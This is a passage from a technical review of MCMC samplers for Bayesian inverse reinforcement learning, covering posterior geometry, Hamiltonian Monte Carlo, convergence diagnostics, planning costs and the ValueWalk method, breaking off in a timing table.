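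Results for nearly log-concave targets still contain an exponential factor, even when the sampler can make long moves. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) analyses Hit-and-Run, which picks a random line through the current point and draws the next point from anywhere along it. If the log density is within δ/2 of a concave function everywhere, the paper's bound grows as n² e^(6δ), together with factors for the target's shape and the starting distribution. For the earlier case of δ = 40, e^(6δ) is about 10^104.

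Large samples can help by making a posterior close to normal. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2007) show in *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples* that a Metropolis random walk then needs on the order of d² steps after burn-in, where d is the number of parameters. This holds even if the log-likelihood has small jumps and is not concave, but the chain must start where most of the probability lies, and the data must inform every direction in parameter space. Giving each state its own reward violates the second condition, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. A few feature weights that the data identify well might satisfy it. When the posterior is far from normal, this bound too becomes exponential in the size of the deviation.

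For targets with no such structure, He and Zhang (2025) prove a lower bound in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*. They consider all densities with limited spread whose log has a gradient that changes at a limited rate. Any algorithm that relies on evaluating the log density and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension for at least one density in this class. Their proof places a small extra lump of probability in one of exponentially many separate balls, so an algorithm has to search nearly all of them to find it.

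Searching only for the posterior's maximum, as Choi and Kim prefer, does not avoid the problem. He and Zhang show that in parts of the same class, optimisation is harder than sampling in the worst case. Choi and Kim's own gradient search may also stop at a local maximum.

However, the lower bound does not show that reward posteriors are hard to sample. It concerns the worst densities in a very broad class, and many reward posteriors do not meet its smoothness condition because Q∗ has kinks. A proof that they are hard to sample would have to construct an MDP and a set of demonstrations whose posterior probability is similarly hard to find.

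## Why do the chains move slowly, and how can one tell?

How fast a chain mixes depends on the shape of the posterior. Reward posteriors have several features that slow mixing, and most of them come from the Boltzmann likelihood, so they affect every sampler that uses it.

### Directions the likelihood does not constrain

The Boltzmann likelihood depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so adding a constant to all the Q-values of one state leaves it unchanged. When each state-action pair has its own reward, every table of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function. Each shift in the Q-values is therefore also a change in the rewards. If the Q-values in each state s fall by an amount Φ(s), the Bellman equation gives the new rewards as

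R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. It has one free number for each state, so N of the N times k dimensions don't affect the likelihood. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that when β and the expert's policy are fully known, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left for rewards of this kind. Rewards that can also depend on the next state have a second ambiguity, because only the average reward over the possible next states affects the expert's choices.

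A 3-by-3 board with 4 actions has 36 state-action rewards, and even unlimited data can determine only 27 combinations of them. A demonstration that visits five of the nine states provides information about only 15, leaving 21 dimensions free. Rewards that depend on the state alone have much less freedom, since the shaped reward must be the same for every action. In most MDPs, the only change this allows is adding the same constant to every reward.

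The chain has to cover the whole width of the prior in the free directions, however much data there is. This takes a long time if the prior is wide, and with an improper prior the chain never finishes. Slow movement in these directions is harmless if the rewards are used only to find a policy for the same environment, because potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal there. It matters when the transition probabilities change, because the formula for R′ contains the old ones.

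A sampler can use these directions because they are known beforehand. If it proposes a random Φ and adds the corresponding change to the rewards, the likelihood stays the same, so the acceptance ratio is the ratio of the priors. The move can change every reward at once and requires no planning.

### Long, narrow regions

The posterior is long and narrow when the data determine some directions well and leave others free. Suppose the rewards in the two-action example are continuous, each with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 10, and the expert picks action 2 in 60 of 100 choices. The data then determine r2 − r1 to within about 0.2, while r1 + r2 keeps its prior spread. The posterior is a band in the plane of the two rewards, with a standard deviation of 10 along its length and 0.14 across it.

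A random walk with the same step size in every direction has to keep its steps to roughly the band's width, because most longer steps would leave the band and be rejected. Its steps along the band have no consistent direction, so after n steps it has typically moved only about √n step lengths. To travel 70 widths, it needs about 70², or nearly 5,000, accepted steps.

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, gives the same argument for two variables with a correlation of 0.98, whose distribution is about 10 times as long as it is wide, and the walk needs around 100 accepted steps. He adds that much larger steps work better in this case. Only 6% of them are accepted, but each accepted step lands at a nearly independent point. This works only if a single direction is narrow. On the 3-by-3 board, up to 27 directions may be narrow, and a large random step would have to stay inside the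 posterior in all of them.

PolicyWalk also moves slowly because it changes one reward at a time. Potential shaping changes several rewards together in fixed proportions, so changing only one usually leads out of the band, and the walk has to zigzag along it in small steps.

The usual remedy is to estimate the posterior's covariance from a preliminary run and rescale the variables so that all directions have similar widths. This helps if the posterior is roughly Gaussian, but the matrix operations require a lot of computation in high dimensions.

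### The ridge between β and the rewards

When β is known, the expert's error rate shows how large the differences between rewards are. If the sampler also infers β, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's does, the error rate no longer shows this, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and R.

In the example with 60 choices out of 100, the data imply that β(r2 − r1) is about 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference between the rewards is therefore 4.1 ± 2.0 at β = 0.1 and 0.041 ± 0.020 at β = 10. The posterior follows a curved ridge that is 100 times narrower at β = 10 than at β = 0.1. No single step size suits both ends, and rescaling the variables by a fixed matrix does not straighten the curve.

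Sampling the product βR and β as separate unknowns helps. The likelihood then depends only on the product, so updating β with the product fixed involves only the priors and a correction for the change of variables. This step also needs no planning.

Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*, use moves of this kind to handle both shifts and changes of scale. They infer the optimal value V of each state, from which the rewards follow by the Bellman equation. In their model, the expert adds Gaussian noise to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total, so the likelihood does not change if all the values shift by a constant, or if the values and the noise are multiplied by the same positive factor.

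The basic sampler alternates between drawing the noisy totals that could have led to the observed choices, given V, and drawing V given those totals. Successive values of V are very similar because the totals stay close to the V that produced them. Parameter expansion adds a step that shifts and rescales all the totals together by random amounts, which takes little extra computation.

In a test with 7 states, 3 actions and 50 observed choices, the basic sampler estimated the value of one state as −3.56. The expanded sampler gave about −8.4, whether it used shifts, rescaling or both, even though it started much further from the answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that parameter expansion is essential for good convergence. Their evidence that it is essential comes from one small data set with improper priors, which do not limit how far the chain can drift. In their other test on the same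 MDP, with proper priors and 20 observations, they report that the extra step reduced the correlation between samples, but not that the basic sampler failed. Their model has different noise from the Boltzmann model, but its likelihood has the same two invariances.

### Separate peaks

An expert may head for a state because its reward is high or because everywhere else has a penalty. Bajgar and colleagues found this ambiguity on a 3-by-3 board where the expert walks to a corner that ends the episode. The true reward in that corner was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values for it. In those samples the other states had negative rewards too, so the expert could have been heading for the corner to escape them.

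These two explanations need not form separate peaks in the posterior. If they have the same optimal policy and the prior is Gaussian, the posterior has no valley on the straight line between them. The chain can move from one to the other by gradually lowering the goal's reward and the other rewards together, although this is slow if the region of high posterior probability is long and narrow.

A valley in the posterior density between two peaks requires the optimal policy to change somewhere on the way from one to the other. This change is most likely in states where the expert was never observed, as in the earlier example of an expert who continues to a junction with two possible rewards. After 300 observations, the density on the best path between the two peaks falls to 0.04% of its peak value, so a chain with small steps crosses very rarely.

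The number of peaks can grow quickly with the number of junctions, and ten independent junctions of this kind give 2^10 = 1,024 peaks. To estimate the reward at one junction, a chain must cross the valley there many times, but it does not have to visit every peak.

Running several chains reveals the problem if they end up at different peaks, but doesn't solve it. Neal points out that runs each confined to one peak cannot validly be pooled. The share of chains at each peak depends on where they started and may differ greatly from the peak's posterior probability. If the analyst can guess where the other peaks are, a proposal that jumps between them is a better solution. At the junction, for example, exchanging r1 and r2 moves the chain directly from one peak to the other. For unknown peaks, Neal suggests tempering, which temporarily flattens the distribution so that the chain can cross the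 low-probability regions between them.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the random walk with long moves in a consistent direction. Neal compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is the reward function, and the height of the surface is

U(R) = −ln[p(D | R) p(R)],

so probable reward functions lie in the valleys. The evidence would only raise or lower the whole surface, so the method does not need it. One step of HMC goes as follows.

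1. Draw a momentum v, with one component for each reward, from a standard normal distribution.

2. Change the momentum by half a step: v ← v − (ε/2)∇U(R), where ε is the step size and ∇U is the slope of the surface.

3. Move the rewards by a full step, R ← R + εv, and compute the slope at the new point.

4. Change the momentum by another half step, using the new slope. Steps 2 to 4 make up one leapfrog step. Repeat them L times.

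5. Accept the final reward function with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H = U(R) + |v|²/2 is the total energy. After a rejection, keep the old reward function.

Exact Hamiltonian dynamics would conserve the total energy, so the sampler would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps conserve energy only approximately, and the acceptance test corrects for the error. The steps are also reversible and preserve volume, so detailed balance holds without further correction.

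In the two-action example with three choices of action 2 and standard normal priors, suppose the chain is at (0,0), where the slope is (1.5, −1.5). With a momentum of (0.2, 0.4) and ε = 0.5, one leapfrog step moves the rewards to (−0.09, 0.39). The energy falls from 2.18 to 2.09, so the sampler accepts the move. The initial momentum alone would have raised both rewards, but the slope changed it so that the step raises r2 and lowers r1, consistent with the three choices of action 2.

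In larger problems, the slope depends on how the optimal Q-values change with the rewards. The derivative of Q∗(s,a) with respect to the reward R(s′,a′) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a′ in s′ if it starts by taking a in s and acts optimally afterwards. Each leapfrog step therefore requires the optimal policy for the reward function at that step.

Neal compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with a random-walk sampler on 100 independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. Each HMC proposal used 150 leapfrog steps, and the random walk made 150 updates per HMC proposal. The errors in HMC's estimated means were roughly a tenth as large as the random walk's, except for the variables with the smallest standard deviations.

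HMC is more sensitive to its step size than a random walk is. For a Gaussian posterior, trajectories become unstable when the step size ε exceeds twice the posterior's narrowest width, and the sampler rejects almost every proposal. This failure is easy to notice if the width is the same everywhere. If the width varies, a step size chosen in a wide region may keep the chain out of a narrow region that has substantial probability. The ridge between β and the rewards creates this risk. Neal recommends drawing the step size at random for each trajectory, so that some trajectories have small enough steps.

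### The no-U-turn rule

The number of leapfrog steps also matters. With too few, HMC behaves like a random walk, and with too many, the trajectory turns round and wastes computation on its way back. Hoffman and Gelman's *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011) chooses the length automatically:

1. Draw a momentum as before, and begin with a trajectory that contains only the current reward function.

2. Choose at random whether to extend the trajectory forwards or backwards in time, and double its length. The first extension is one leapfrog step, the next is two, then four, and so on.

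3. Let R⁻ and R⁺ be the two ends of the trajectory and v⁻ and v⁺ their momenta. Stop if (R⁺ − R⁻)·v⁺ or (R⁺ − R⁻)·v⁻ is negative, because extending the trajectory at that end would bring the two ends closer together. Apply the same test to the smaller segments built along the way.

4. Choose the next reward function from the points on the trajectory, using a rule that satisfies detailed balance.

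The sampler doubles the path in random directions so that the same trajectory could be built from any of the points that step 4 may choose. If it only ran forwards until the path turned round, a path started from the far end might stop somewhere else, which would violate detailed balance. The sampler still needs a step size, which it tunes during warm-up.

Bajgar and colleagues used this method with 100 warm-up steps and 1,000 samples on their 3-by-3 board. They collected a million samples with the original random-walk version of PolicyWalk because its samples were much more strongly correlated.

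### Kinks in the posterior

The log posterior is continuous, but its slope jumps wherever the optimal policy changes. A random walk can cross these kinks without difficulty, but they affect HMC because leapfrog steps rely on the slope changing smoothly. With step size ε, the energy error of a trajectory is proportional to ε² on a smooth surface, and crossing a kink adds an error proportional to ε. The acceptance test keeps the samples correct, but many kinks lead to a smaller step size or more rejections.

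Bajgar and colleagues smooth the kinks by replacing the value of the best action in the Bellman equation with a softmax-weighted average over all actions. This makes the posterior differentiable but changes it slightly. With two actions, the average is below the maximum by at most 0.28 divided by the softmax's inverse temperature. A high inverse temperature therefore keeps the change small but makes the smoothed kinks sharper.

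### How the number of steps grows with dimension

Let d be the number of unknown rewards. The theory of how the samplers slow down as d grows is simple if the posterior is a product of independent components with the same smooth shape and the chain has already converged. Each proposal then raises the energy slightly on average in every component, and these increases add up, so the step size h must shrink as d grows to keep the total constant.

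For a random walk, the average increase per component is proportional to h², so the step size h must be proportional to d^(−1/2), where d is the dimension. The Langevin method, which is HMC with a single leapfrog step, has an average increase proportional to h⁶, so h can be proportional to d^(−1/6). *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis, 2026) derives both results from one argument, and *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives the same rates. For longer HMC trajectories, the average increase is proportional to h⁴. *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos, Pillai and colleagues, 2010) proves that h should then be proportional to d^(−1/4) and that the most efficient acceptance rate approaches 65.1%.

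| Method | Step size | Steps per nearly independent sample | Increase from 9 to 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | d^(−1/2) | d | 16-fold |
| Langevin | d^(−1/6) | d^(1/3) | 2.5-fold |
| HMC | d^(−1/4) | d^(1/4) | 2-fold |

In high dimensions, HMC needs smaller steps than the Langevin method but fewer of them, because successive steps continue in the same direction. The table shows only the number of steps, but in reward inference each step also becomes slower as the number of states grows, because planning takes longer.

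Real reward posteriors do not satisfy these assumptions. The failure of independence matters least. Neal notes that rotating the variables makes them dependent without affecting either HMC or a random walk whose proposals are the same in all directions. Unequal widths matter more, especially for the Langevin method. In Dobson and colleagues' formula, a component ten times narrower than the rest counts as 100 ordinary components for a random walk and as a million for the Langevin method. Their conditions also require several continuous derivatives, which a posterior with kinks does not have. The theory also describes only a chain that has already converged, so it cannot be used to estimate the time needed to find a second peak.

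### R-hat and effective sample size

R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, compares several chains started from different points. Let W be the average variance of a quantity within the chains, B the variance of the chains' means, and n the number of samples per chain. Then

R-hat = √[((n − 1)W/n + B) / W].

If all the chains cover the same distribution, their means nearly agree and R-hat is close to 1. Bajgar and colleagues report values of at most 1.01 for every reward on their 3-by-3 board.

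In the junction example with 300 observations, suppose one of two chains is stuck near r1 = 4.2, r2 = 0 and the other near r1 = 0, r2 = 4.2. R-hat for r1 is then about 4, a clear warning. But if both chains are stuck at the same peak, R-hat is close to 1 and the problem goes unnoticed. If four chains are each equally likely to reach either peak, all four reach the same peak one time in eight. If only one starting point in 20 leads to the second peak, all four chains miss it 81% of the time.

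R-hat also depends on which quantity the analyst checks. The two peaks have the same height and predict the same observed behaviour, so R-hat for the log posterior or for the expert's probability of continuing is close to 1 even when the chains are at different peaks. In directions that the likelihood does not constrain, R-hat may be large for individual rewards even though the chains agree on the policy. It is therefore best to compute R-hat for the quantities that the analysis will use, and to start some chains at reward functions that represent known rival explanations.

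The effective sample size measures how much information a chain's correlated samples contain. If ρ_t is the correlation between samples t steps apart, a chain of n samples has an effective sample size of

n / (1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + …)).

Suppose successive samples have a correlation of 0.99 and the correlation decays geometrically with lag. Then 10,000 samples estimate the posterior mean about as precisely as 50 independent ones. For a reward with a posterior standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the estimated mean is 10/√50 ≈ 1.4, compared with 0.1 for 10,000 independent samples.

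Running time per effective sample gives a fair comparison between samplers. Bajgar and colleagues found that switching PolicyWalk from a random walk to HMC made little difference with 9 states, but with 144 states it reduced the time per effective sample from 246 to 18 seconds. HMC's advantage grew about 12-fold, more than the 8-fold growth idealised theory predicts.

Like R-hat, the effective sample size does not detect peaks that the chain has not visited. A chain that moves quickly around one peak has low autocorrelation and a large effective sample size, even if it has never reached another peak that holds half the posterior probability.

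### A sampler that needed more than 300 sweeps

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) gives an example of slow mixing. It assumes that the demonstrations come from several experts with different rewards, and infers both the rewards and which demonstrations belong together. The test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with 16 features. Two simulated experts, one attracted to red objects and the other to blue, provided ten demonstrations of 20 steps each.

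In each sweep, the Gibbs sampler reassigns every demonstration to an existing group or a new one, then proposes a small random change to each group's reward weights. The study measures how well the grouping matches the true one with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

After 300 sweeps the sampler had three groups and an index of 0.458. It gave the same result for three values of the parameter that controls how readily new groups form, and for three proposal sizes. All these runs used the same random seed and apparently reached the same intermediate grouping, so their agreement doesn't show that the sampler had converged. The main run continued to 500 sweeps and found the two true groups, with an index of 1.

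The study also reports that the sampler found two groups by about sweep 250, which is hard to reconcile with three groups at sweep 300 under the same settings. Single runs don't show how often the sampler gets stuck or for how long. Repeating them would have taken little time, since 500 sweeps took 134 seconds.

The reward weights had probably not converged even when the grouping was perfect. In the main run, proposals changed each weight by about 0.01. If the sampler made one proposal per group in each sweep, as the description suggests, 500 sweeps would typically move a weight by at most 0.01 × √500 = 0.22, whereas the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The weights could change faster only when a new group replaced an old one. The reported error also suggests that the weights had not converged. After scaling to unit length, the inferred weights were on average 1.36 from the true ones,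 close to the distance of 1.41 between two perpendicular unit vectors. The study nevertheless describes the weights as accurately recovered.

The study then divided the demonstrations among several processors. In runs of 100 sweeps, eight workers were 4.79 times as fast as one, but the index fell from 0.80 to 0.14. With 16 workers it was 0.035. The index fell because the program merged the workers' results incorrectly. Each worker updated the reward weights independently, and the program treated two groups as the same only if their weights agreed to within 10^−6. They rarely did after the updates, so the program counted copies of the same group as different groups, and with 16 workers the number of groups rose to between 16 and 18. The study proposes letting one process update all the weights and send them to the workers, but did not test this.

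Running eight complete chains on the eight processors would have avoided the merging fault. Each chain would still have taken as long to leave an intermediate grouping, but the runs would have shown whether chains with different seeds reach the same grouping.

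## What does each step cost, and can planning be taken out of the loop?

A sampler's running time is the number of effective samples required, times the steps per effective sample, times the time per step. HMC reduces the number of steps per effective sample. Planning takes most of the time in each step, because computing the likelihood of a proposed reward function requires its optimal Q-values. A chain that needs 1,000 steps per effective sample and 10 milliseconds per step takes nearly three hours to produce 1,000 effective samples.

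### The cost of one planning problem

The usual planner, value iteration, applies the Bellman equation in repeated sweeps. With N states and k actions, each sweep averages over up to N next states for each of the Nk state-action pairs, which takes about N²k multiplications. On a 12-by-12 board with 4 actions, that is about 83,000. If each action can lead to only three squares, a program that skips impossible moves needs about 1,700 per sweep.

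Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so ln(1000)/ln(1/γ) sweeps are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. That is 66 sweeps for γ = 0.9, 688 for γ = 0.99 and 6,905 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the number of sweeps grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the expert looks.

Longer demonstrations require more accurate planning. An error of e in the Q-values can change the log probability of each observed action by up to 2βe. With β = 1 and 500 observations, an error of 0.001 can therefore change the likelihood by a factor of up to 2.7, enough to alter many accept/reject decisions.

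Policy iteration replaces the sweeps with exact policy evaluation. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a system of N linear equations, one per state, and solving it by standard elimination takes about N³/3 multiplications. With 144 states, each evaluation takes about 1 million multiplications, compared with 57 million for 688 full sweeps, and policy iteration usually needs only a few rounds. But with ten times as many states, policy evaluation takes 1,000 times as long, while a sweep takes only 100 times as long. With five rounds, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, sweeps need fewer multiplications than policy iteration above about 1,700 states.

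### Reusing earlier plans

PolicyWalk saves some of this work by keeping the old policy and replanning only when that policy stops being optimal. Checking whether the policy is still optimal takes N³ operations if the program solves the linear equations afresh each time, but storing the inverse matrix (I − γT^π)⁻¹ avoids this. Changing one reward by δ changes the state values by δ times one column of the inverse, so updating them takes N multiplications, and comparing the actions then takes at most N²k. If the optimal policy switches in a single state, the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse in about N² operations.

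These savings in computation depend on small proposals. Stored plans help less with HMC, because a trajectory changes every reward at once and may cross several changes of policy.

Value iteration can also start from an earlier solution. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) starts each run from the value function of the last accepted reward function. If a proposal changes one reward by 1% of Rmax, the optimal values change by at most 1% of Rmax/(1 − γ), whereas a start from zero may be off by as much as Rmax/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and a final error of 0.1% of Rmax/(1 − γ), starting from the earlier values takes 230 sweeps instead of 688. The number of sweeps still grows with 1/(1 − γ), and the time per sweep still grows with N.

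If the candidate rewards form a finite list, the program can plan for each of them once and store the results. Cundy and Filan did this for a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another to reach a target page. Each possible target defines one reward function. Value iteration required by far the most computation of any part of the likelihood, so they ran it for all the targets beforehand.

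Cundy and Filan's other test also used MCMC, though it may not have been necessary. A taxi driver moves on a 5-by-5 grid in which up to five unknown cells can be entered without penalty. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million possible reward functions, but they count the same set of cells again for each order in which it can be listed. Ignoring order leaves 68,406. At a tenth of a second per planning problem, solving them all would take about two hours and give the exact posterior, including the evidence. Sampling makes more sense in their harder version, which has about 48 million combinations because they also infer which of some 700 sets of routes the driver has memorized.

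### Sampling near the demonstrations

A demonstration usually covers a small part of a large state space and says little about the rest. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore focus the inference on states similar to those the expert visited. Michini's doctoral thesis describes a method of this kind in detail (*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, 2013). It gives each state a relevance score,

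ρ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_s′ exp(−|s − s′|²/2σ²),

where the sum runs over the states in the demonstrations, σ sets how far their influence reaches, and Z scales the largest score to 1. The sampler picks a state at random, keeps it with probability ρ(s) or picks again, and then raises or lowers the reward of the chosen state. Rewards far from the demonstrations stay at their initial value, the most probable one under the prior.

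The method reduces the number of steps, but not the computation each step requires. After every proposal, the program still solves the whole MDP, starting from the previous policy.

Michini tested it on a 15-by-15 grid divided by walls into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The test counted how many of the expert's 5,000 choices disagreed with the optimal policy for the current reward function. Standard PolicyWalk levelled off at about 500 disagreements after about 600 sampling steps. A second change, a cooling schedule, made convergence about three times as fast. Cooling and relevance scores together made it about ten times as fast and halved the final number of disagreements. The simulated expert acted at random 5% of the time, so about 190 choices would disagree even with the policy it otherwise followed.

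A narrow relevance function (σ = 0.1) converged faster than a wide one (σ = 1) but to a worse result. With σ = 0.1, a state one square from the demonstrations scores practically zero, so the sampler changes only the rewards of states the expert visited.

Most of this speed-up is for finding a reward function that fits, which is a different task from sampling the posterior. The cooling schedule raises the ratio of posterior densities to a power that starts at 25 and increases by 1 every 50 steps. Raising a Gaussian posterior to the 25th power divides its standard deviation by five, so the samples greatly understate the uncertainty. The relevance scores are less harmful because they don't depend on the rewards. The proposals therefore remain symmetric, and the long-run distribution is still the posterior as long as every state can be selected. In a run of practical length, however, the distant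 rewards never move, so a reward that the data don't constrain appears to have no uncertainty. Even the standard sampler had proposed fewer than three changes per reward on average across the 225 rewards by step 600, far too few for its samples to represent the posterior.

Later in the thesis, Michini shrinks the planning problem with real-time dynamic programming. The planner starts with the demonstrated states and their neighbours, runs value iteration on those alone, and simulates the resulting policy from a demonstrated state. It adds any new states the simulation reaches, and their neighbours, and repeats until no new ones appear. On large grids this was about ten times as fast as solving the full MDP. The method suits the model in that part of the thesis, which explains behaviour by a series of subgoals. Each candidate reward function has a single rewarded state, which the expert visited,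 so it is always among the states the planner starts with. With a separate unknown reward in every state, the planner could miss a large reward just outside the explored region that would change the Q-values.

For a small flying robot, whose positions and speeds would take over 10^10 states to tabulate, Michini avoids planning altogether. Instead, the likelihood of an action depends on how close it is to the action an existing controller would take to reach the subgoal. The whole process, from recording a person's hand movements to flying the learned route, took about ten seconds. The method needs a controller that can steer the robot to any candidate subgoal, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary reward functions.

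### One Bellman update per proposal

Econometricians face the same problem when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a worker or firm looks ahead and picks among a few actions, and the analyst infers the parameters θ of its payoffs from the choices. Each action's payoff includes a random shock that the analyst can't see, which has the same role as the Boltzmann noise. According to Norets (2009), Imai, Jain and Ching were the first to address the computational burden of solving such a model at every MCMC step.

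In *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Imai, Jain and Ching (2009) spread the planning over the whole run. Their algorithm keeps the value functions from recent proposals.

1. Propose new parameters θ′.

2. Estimate the value function at θ′ as a weighted average of the stored ones,

V̂(s,θ′) = Σ_n w_n V_n(s), with w_n = K_h(θ′ − θ_n) / Σ_m K_h(θ′ − θ_m).

Here θ_n is the proposal for which the program computed V_n, and K_h is a bell-shaped function of width h, so proposals close to θ′ get the most weight. The program does the same for the current parameters.

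3. Compute the likelihoods from these estimates, and accept or reject θ′ by the usual Metropolis–Hastings rule.

4. Apply the Bellman equation once to V̂ at θ′, and store the result for later steps.

Each stored function is the result of applying one more sweep to an average. Each step performs only one sweep, but the sweeps accumulate as the chain returns to the same neighbourhood. *A Practitioner’s Guide to Bayesian Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models* contrasts this with the conventional approach, which leaves most of the information from past iterations unused. If the states are continuous, the program can also use a different small set of states at each step, so the grid becomes denser during the run.

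The sampler is no longer a Markov chain, because whether it accepts a proposal depends on value functions from many steps back. The usual convergence theory therefore doesn't apply, so Imai and colleagues prove separately that the estimated value functions converge to the true ones and that the distribution of the draws converges to the posterior. The proof assumes bounded parameters and payoffs, a known discount factor below 1, and proposals that can reach any part of the parameter space. The sampler must also average over a growing number of past steps while eventually discarding the oldest, and h must shrink slowly to zero.

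How slowly depends on the number of parameters, J. The proof requires N_past × h^(9J) to grow without limit, where N_past is the number of stored functions in the average. Halving h therefore takes more than 2^(9J) times as many stored functions, which is 262,144 times for two parameters and about 10^24 times for nine. This condition is sufficient for the proof, and fewer stored functions may be enough in practice, but any method that averages over neighbours has a similar difficulty. If past proposals cover the parameter space evenly, only one in 10^J lies within 5% of the range on either side of θ′ in every parameter, which is one in 100 for two parameters and one in a billion for nine. The method suits a payoff function with a few parameters, but it probably can't handle a separate reward for each state of even a 3-by-3 board.

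Imai and colleagues report that their method was about five times as fast as a conventional maximum likelihood estimator, and much more accurate, in a simulated market that firms enter and leave. The comparison doesn't measure the gain over MCMC with full planning, because the conventional estimator didn't use MCMC.

### Observed gradients

An observer who sees more than the expert's actions may not need to plan. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers an adversary's radar that is still learning how to operate. The radar adjusts a vector of settings θ by stochastic gradient steps, using noisy estimates of the gradient of its expected reward J(θ). The observer sees each setting the radar tries and the noisy gradient there, and estimates J as the data arrive.

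The estimator uses Langevin dynamics, a random walk that follows the gradient with added noise. The estimator is passive because the observer can't choose where to measure the gradient. With suitably scaled noise, the walk spends time near each θ in proportion to exp(J(θ)), so the log of its long-run density is J plus a constant.

These assumptions differ greatly from those of Bayesian IRL. A recording of a driver contains states and actions but no gradients, and an expert who has finished learning may no longer compute any. The walk also moves through the learner's settings to estimate one reward function, so it gives no posterior over reward functions. It avoids planning because its data include gradients, which aren't available in the problems that PolicyWalk addresses.

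### ValueWalk: propose the values, then compute the rewards

Planning is slow in one direction only. Getting Q-values from rewards means solving the Bellman equation, but getting rewards from Q-values takes a single subtraction:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′).

ValueWalk, a sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes Q-values and computes the corresponding rewards. It works in this direction because computing rewards from Q-values (the inverse Bellman step) takes only N²k multiplications for N states and k actions, the same as one sweep of value iteration.

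For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and one state has two actions, "stay", which returns to the state, and "leave", which ends the episode. If the proposed Q-values are 5 for staying and 3 for leaving, the rewards are 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 and 3. But computing the state's value of 5 from those rewards, to within 0.01, takes about 50 sweeps of value iteration starting from zero.

Nothing is lost by working in this direction when each state-action pair has its own reward, because every table of Q-values is then optimal for exactly one reward function. The prior, however, is a density over rewards, and the sampler needs a density over Q-values. The two differ by a factor that measures how the map from Q to R stretches or compresses volume:

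p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) det(I − γP̄), where P̄(s,a; s′,a′) = T(s′ | s,a) π_Q(a′ | s′).

P̄ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to another under π_Q, the policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value. The determinant is always positive because γ is below 1. It depends on Q only through the policy, so the program can store it until the policy changes.

With these pieces, ValueWalk evaluates a proposed table Q in five stages.

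1. Find the best action in each state under Q.

2. Compute R by the inverse Bellman step.

3. Evaluate the prior at R and multiply it by the determinant.

4. Compute the likelihood directly from Q with the Boltzmann formula.

5. Multiply the results of the last two stages to get the posterior density, up to the evidence.

HMC does this at every leapfrog step. The gradient it needs is easy to compute because calculating the density from Q requires no planning loop. The sampler accepts or rejects Q and R together. Bajgar and colleagues prove that if the chain over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, so does the accompanying chain over rewards.

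The determinant equals det(I − γT^π), where T^π is the N-by-N transition matrix of the same policy. Calculating it directly from P̄, which has Nk rows and columns, takes on the order of (Nk)³ operations. With 4 actions, using the smaller matrix makes the calculation 64 times as fast.

Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, but this can't hold in general. In the one-state example, the determinant is 1 when leaving is better and 1 − γ = 0.1 when staying is better. Under independent standard normal priors on the two rewards, each action is equally likely to be better. Without the determinant, the sampler would give staying ten times as much prior weight as leaving, so its prior probability would be 0.91 instead of 0.5. The omission is harmless if the data leave little doubt about the optimal policy, because the determinant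 is then almost constant over the posterior. It does the most harm with short demonstrations, when the prior matters most.

Bajgar and colleagues use a smoothed maximum to avoid kinks, which introduces a smaller inaccuracy. The smoothing makes the policy vary continuously with Q, so the exact volume factor has terms that the published determinant lacks. These terms are significant only where the Q-values of two actions are close.

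ValueWalk can also handle unknown transition probabilities T. The sampler proposes T along with Q, and the posterior includes a prior over T and the likelihood of the observed transitions. Every change to T would require replanning in PolicyWalk, whereas ValueWalk only has to use the new T in the inverse Bellman step and recompute the determinant, which also depends on T.

Singh, Chopin and Whiteley's 2012 sampler drew samples of values before ValueWalk did. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), a variational method, uses a related calculation but with a single estimate of the Q-values instead of a distribution over them.

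### Timings on three boards

Bajgar and colleagues compared three samplers on square boards with one unknown reward per state. The table gives the time in seconds per effective sample.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
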